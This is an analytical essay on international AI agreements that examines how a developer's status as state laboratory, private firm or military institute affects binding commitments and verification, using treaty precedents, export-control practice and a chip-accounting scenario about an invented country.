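When a state laboratory signs as a company, its commitment does not bind its government. Suppose TII set a threshold and one of its models crossed it. Abu Dhabi's research council could order TII to release the model anyway. TII would then have broken its commitment, but the government would not have broken any, because it did not sign. The council could also move the project to a new institute that had not signed. TII would still be in compliance, and the commitments would not cover the dangerous model.

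Negotiators could close this gap without removing TII from the list. They could ask the government for a short letter promising not to instruct TII to break its commitments, and to apply the same commitments to any body that takes over TII's work. A minister with authority over the council would need to sign the letter.

The opposite error is to treat a private company as the state. If the organisers in Seoul had treated Zhipu as part of the Chinese government, they would have had to ask Beijing to sign for it. China did not join either of the governments' statements at that summit, so there would probably have been no Chinese promise at all. Zhipu's promise may be weak, since the company was not in METR's survey, but outsiders can still ask the company about a specific promise.

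Officials might also assume that a government's promise binds a company that never made it. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. Lim and Kok report that, according to the agencies, the firms probably did this with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

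If China had promised only that its own agencies would not copy American models, the companies' alleged conduct would not break that promise just because officials knew about it. But if China had promised to prevent copying by anyone in its territory, evidence that officials knew and did nothing would strongly suggest a breach. The agencies' claim could therefore be irrelevant or central depending on which promise China had made, even though the companies' ownership would be the same.

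### Wording that does not depend on status

Treaty drafters have dealt with the mixture of public and private actors in several ways.

| Approach | Example | Who is covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | Seoul commitments | Developers that agree | A government can use another developer |
| Different duties for public and private actors | Council of Europe convention | Both, but unequally | Parties can dispute who acts for the state |
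| Exclusion by use | EU AI Act | Any provider, except for excluded uses | A developer can relabel a project as military |
| Responsibility for "national activities" | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Government and private activities | Unclear which activities are national |
| Persons under a state's jurisdiction or control | Mine ban treaty (1997) | Anyone the state has legal or actual power over | The state needs the laws to enforce it |

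The last approach suits AI best. A clause could say that each government "shall not release a covered model without the agreed tests, and shall prevent any person under its jurisdiction or control from doing so". The first half binds the state itself, including a ministry laboratory that has no separate legal identity and might not count as a "person". The second half requires the state to hold everyone else under its jurisdiction or control to the same rule. Officials would not need to know how much of Zhipu the government owns, or whether the national AI fund has a veto at DeepSeek.

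"Jurisdiction" here means legal authority, which a state normally has over people and companies in its territory. "Control" covers places where a state has power in practice, such as a military base abroad, but does not clearly cover a foreign company the state owns. If Abu Dhabi bought a laboratory in Norway, Norway would have to enforce the tests, but the clause should also forbid Abu Dhabi from using its shares to avoid them. Otherwise the drafters would have to bring back an ownership test.

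Two governments will sometimes have jurisdiction over the same developer. A company with managers in Tokyo and engineers in Shenzhen would have to satisfy both Japan and China. This is mostly an advantage, since the developer cannot escape its obligations by moving its head office. The treaty would need to specify which government reports an incident first. The simplest rule is that the government of the country where the computers running the model are located reports first and must tell the other government.

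A stronger objection is that the clause could increase state control over private laboratories. A government that has to prevent every unsafe release could use that duty to justify putting inspectors in a company, demanding access to its models and approving its research plans, and some governments would welcome the chance. Drafters can limit this by listing the tests and information that a government may require and leaving other decisions to the developer.

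Applying a treaty's rules equally to everyone does not help if the treaty excludes defence, because a ministry can then exempt a model by calling it military. Governments are unlikely to accept inspections of their weapons programmes under a general AI agreement, but they might accept a narrower exclusion for particular military uses that still requires the tests before anyone releases the same model to the public.

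Company signatures would still be useful alongside such a clause. A government can require a test, but the developer knows which tests its model is likely to fail and can promise to publish more than the law requires. A state laboratory should also sign as a developer, with its ministry signing separately for the government. If the United States remains unwilling to regulate its developers, negotiators may be able to get only company signatures from the American side. They should record these as company promises, without implying that the US government backs them.

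## Verification when a developer's status is disputed

Other governments will want to check that a developer keeps a safety commitment, whoever signs it. The developer's status affects four things an inspector needs: a list of sites, the right to enter them, records to compare with what is there, and someone accountable for any refusal.

| What the inspector needs | Private developer | State laboratory | Military institute |
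|---|---|---|---|
| List of sites | The government has to collect it from the company | The ministry already has it | The list itself may be secret |
| Access | The company's consent or, in some countries, a warrant | The ministry's permission | The armed forces' permission |
| Records | The company may claim trade secrets | The ministry may claim official secrecy | Usually classified |
| Someone answerable for refusal | The company, and the government if it fails to act | The state | The state |

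Inspectors who mistake a state laboratory for a company may get the director's consent and then find that the ministry has closed the building. If they mistake a company for a state laboratory, they could spend months negotiating with a ministry that has no legal power to let them in.

Governments have inspected state and private sites under the same treaty before. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. To verify the ban, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet state factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a private company's plant in Magna, Utah.

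### How chemical weapons inspectors enter private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons. Each government must declare the relevant plants on its territory, whether they belong to a ministry, a state-owned company or a private firm. It must also pass laws that prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention forbids governments to do. Companies' duties come from these national laws, so they don't sign the convention themselves.

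Inspections also cover military laboratories. A government may make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to test protective equipment, but it has to declare the laboratory and admit inspectors. Britain does this at Porton Down, its military research site. Reclassifying a civilian laboratory as military would therefore change which rules apply without ending inspections.

In the United States, inspectors need the consent of a private plant's owner or operator, who can refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse, the government has to ask a judge for a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection. For a "challenge inspection", which another government requests because it suspects a breach, officials need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

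If Congress adopted the same rules for AI, private status could make access slower but more dependable. A private developer could delay inspectors, but a judge could overrule it. Officials could open a state laboratory at once because it would have no private owner to protect. But if they chose not to, foreign inspectors could not ask an American judge to overrule them.

Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The convention lets governments protect secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment or removing papers. The American exception would matter more for AI, because leading private developers have military contracts. A president could cite such a contract to keep inspectors out of a data centre that mostly serves ordinary customers.

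The convention is good evidence that routine inspections can cover public and private plants. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is weak evidence that inspectors could enter a site whose government wanted to hide it.

### How nuclear sites can leave the inspection list

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The inspections apply whether a reactor belongs to the state or to an electricity company. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out and deals with the government in either case.

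The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections voluntarily and on easier terms than other members. The United States excludes sites with "direct national security significance" and can remove sites from the list it offers. China chooses which civilian sites to offer. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes IAEA inspectors in China working alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, both inside party-led ministries, and suggests the arrangement as a precedent for AI. The arrangement shows that inspectors can work through regulators who are not independent, but only at sites the government has agreed to open.

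An AI agreement between nuclear powers might copy these easier terms. Suppose Quarrick, an invented private developer, has a data centre on its country's list. The defence ministry signs a contract with Quarrick, declares that the data centre has national security significance and removes it from the list. Inspectors then have to leave, although the chips, staff and model have not changed and Quarrick may even keep its civilian customers.

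The stricter nuclear rules contain a partial remedy. A country without nuclear weapons may take material out of inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but it must first make arrangements with the IAEA and then keep the agency informed of the total amount. Under a similar AI rule, Quarrick's government would have to give notice, let inspectors count the chips before they left the regime, and declare any chips it added later. Inspectors would still know how much computing power had left, though not how it was being used.

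Inspecting only declared sites has failed before. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied on mechanical checks of individual facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A similar assessment for AI would cover chip imports, power supplies and military research, even if the agreement gave inspectors no right to enter military sites.

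### What recent AI proposals assume about developers

The most detailed proposals contain little about ownership, but they include assumptions about who might cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments are closely involved in the largest projects. It calls for checks that could withstand a state willing to spend billions of dollars to hide a violation.

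Verification methods would work the same way in a company's data centre as in a ministry's, but they must be harder to cheat in a ministry's. To cheat, a private developer whose government wants it to comply has to deceive regulators and its own employees, while a state laboratory may have an intelligence service to help it. For example, inspectors might measure power use to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one. Scher and Thiergart think a developer could disguise training by making it about 20% slower. Few companies would accept that slowdown, but a government easily could. Inspectors who wrongly treat a state developer as private may therefore choose checks that are too weak.

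They also discuss methods that are harder to fool:

- **Repeating part of the training.** The developer records how it trained a model, and inspectors repeat small parts of the process in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. This requires access to code and model weights, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.
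- **Limiting connections between chips.** Inspectors divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's text but not the data needed to train a large model across many groups. Inspectors can check this with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.
- **Adding a secure processor.** A small tamper-proof computer beside each AI chip records or restricts what the chip does. The hardware still needs one to three years of development, and each side must trust that the other has not built in a secret way around it.

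Limited connections are the most promising of the three for a state laboratory because they reveal the least. However, better methods of training across distant data centres could make them ineffective, and the limits may also slow permitted work with images or video.

Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to build AI data centres away from military bases and from computers used for other work. This would remove a common reason for refusing inspectors access, which is that they might see unrelated secrets. The advice is much less useful if the AI project itself is a military secret.

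On November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a proposal aimed at the two leading AI powers. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

Oversight presumably relies on people such as inspectors and auditors. Somebody has to admit them, so a developer's status would matter a great deal. Technical proofs and equipment built into data centres should depend less on ownership, though governments would still have to agree where to install the equipment. Checking the claim that "these chips did not train a model above the limit" also does not require agreement on which developers are military. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable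 arrangements will require further testing and work with public authorities and industry.

Other proposals depend more on intelligence agencies. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside a joint technical body, which would share all its information with both. Satellites and intercepted messages don't require a developer's consent, so the developer's status would not limit their use. But a government that relied on secret sources might be unable to show other countries its evidence.

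*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds much weaker prospects for verifying detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, because of political obstacles. On that view, a military institute that trains models in a data centre is technically no harder to check than a company, and the difficulty is getting its government to agree.

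### When a government blocks a check on a company

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already verifies foreign buyers by visiting them before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. In China, BIS needs the Ministry of Commerce's cooperation for these visits, so a company cannot arrange an inspection alone and can suffer if its government refuses.

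In October 2022, BIS (2022) put 31 Chinese parties on its Unverified List because it could not complete checks "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control". The listing is not a finding that a company broke the rules, but suppliers must get a signed statement from the company before shipping it anything that needs no licence, and must file export data for all controlled goods they send it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*).

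According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS allows 60 days for a check before it puts a company on the Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevents a check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which is a much heavier penalty. For a check requested on January 1, the deadlines would be March 2 and May 1, even if the company had offered to admit inspectors on the first day.

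JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* notes that the restrictions increase whether the company or its government is at fault. One of the 31 parties was the memory chip maker YMTC, which the article describes as state-owned. Penalising a state-owned company for the state's refusal to allow a check is easier to defend than penalising a private one, since the state bears some of the cost. A private company has to persuade officials over whom it has no control.

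BIS does remove companies from the Unverified List once it has checked them. It removed nine Chinese parties in the same October rule, and *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* reports that it later removed another 27 entities. FinIntegrity, which says the list is "not intended to be punitive", notes that BIS removed a Chinese company and a Saudi one in October 2024. These removals suggest that the threat of being added to the Entity List encourages governments to allow checks, although officials may have had other reasons for allowing them.

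An AI agreement could assign blame more fairly by requiring inspectors to record who refused them access. A company that refused would lose its own access to chips, while a government that blocked a visit would risk the whole country's supply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something close to the second penalty. An international agency would monitor each country's regulation of AI developers, and a country without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This proposal makes the government responsible, but it would also hurt compliant private developers if their government refused to open a single military laboratory.

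Inspectors can be deceived even when they have access to a site. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should test whether the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them round.

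BIS also has too few staff to visit every buyer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest accrediting private auditors. KAUST, a Saudi university, already has outside oversight of this kind. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy is the Commerce-approved security consultant for an AI chip installation there, and recommends making such oversight a regular part of chip deals. The firm has a commercial interest in that recommendation, but the arrangement shows that a supplier country can make access a condition of a sale before a dispute about the buyer's status arises.

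### A country that declares five developers and omits a sixth

Orvania, an invented country, joins an agreement that requires tests before large training runs. It declares five developers with 80,000 working H100 chips and 1,000 scrapped ones. It leaves out a sixth organisation, which has 12,000 H100s in three buildings on army land, because Orvania considers that organisation a military institute and not a developer.

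Suppliers' records show that Orvania bought 93,000 H100s over three years, so 12,000 are missing. Ordinary breakdowns cannot explain that many. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, Orvania would have lost at most about 1,250 chips in three years, and it has already declared 1,000 of those losses.

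There are enough missing chips for a training run that could draw extra scrutiny. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 12,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about eight months. Belfield describes that amount of computation as a common threshold for such scrutiny.

Inspectors would have several other ways to look for the institute.

| Method | Would it detect the sixth developer? |
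|---|---|
| Comparing chip sales with declared chips | Yes, unless Orvania smuggled the chips or made them secretly |
| Location signals from registered chips | It would show that chips were missing or had moved, if their security held |
| Satellite images | They might show the buildings, but probably not what is inside |
| National power records | Perhaps, if the army uses the public grid |
| Power readings at the five declared developers | No |
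| Accounting for how the declared chips spent their time | No |
| Repeating parts of declared training runs | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly, and they could also explain what the institute does |

Power use is limited evidence. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. At that rate, the institute would use about 14 megawatts, or less than 5 in each building. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. The army could also generate its own electricity, which would not appear in the grid's records.

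Location checks measure how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow response proves little about distance because the network may be congested or someone may have added a delay. If the institute disconnected its chips, inspectors would know that 12,000 had stopped responding, but not where they were.

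Chip sales are the best starting point. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Tracking works much less well for chips sold before anyone kept a register. If Orvania had bought from resellers in several countries, the sales estimate could be off by more than 12,000 chips.

The five declared developers could pass every inspection without revealing the sixth. Inspecting them might help indirectly, for instance if an engineer who had moved from one of them to the institute agreed to an interview. A whistleblower could reveal what the institute was training, which chip records cannot show, but inspectors can't count on one coming forward.

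Suppose inspectors find the gap and Orvania admits that the army has the chips. If the agreement covers every large group of AI chips under Orvania's jurisdiction or control, omitting these chips is itself a breach. If it covers only "developers" or exempts national security sites, the institute may be operating lawfully, whatever it is training.

A compromise would let inspectors enter the buildings, count the chips and check the connections between them, but not read the institute's code. Orvania could cover unrelated equipment, as governments may do during chemical inspections. The inspection could show that the chips lacked the connections needed for a large training run, but it would not prove that a model was safe.

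### Whether checking chips settles the question

Inspectors can avoid some of the dispute by counting chips instead of classifying companies. They don't need to trace shareholders to count a chip, which performs the same calculations for an army as for a start-up. Orvania's inspectors found the gap without deciding whether the institute was a developer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed successfully. The preparations include secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing private information.

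Someone must still be accountable for the chips. One company may own them, a second may run the data centre and a third may train the model. If 12,000 chips disappear, inspectors need to know which company had to report the move. BIS's new rule on remote access also measures computing power, but applying it still requires knowing where the customer is headquartered and who needs the licence.

Counting chips will also become less reliable. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for two years, the institute could do the same work with about 1,300 H100s, roughly the number Orvania might lose to ordinary breakdowns over a few years. Inspectors could no longer tell whether missing chips had broken or were being used in a hidden project, and would have to rely more on records, interviews and tests of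 the models. These methods require the developer's cooperation or a government that can compel it.

The reply is therefore right about responsibility, but inspectors do not have to settle the developer's status before responsibility can be assigned. A chip register could name an owner and an operator for each site, and operators could record who uses the chips. The government would be responsible for any chips in its territory that nobody else had declared. If Orvania then said that the army ran the three buildings, inspectors would know which ministry to ask for access, and the 12,000 chips would still count towards the national total.
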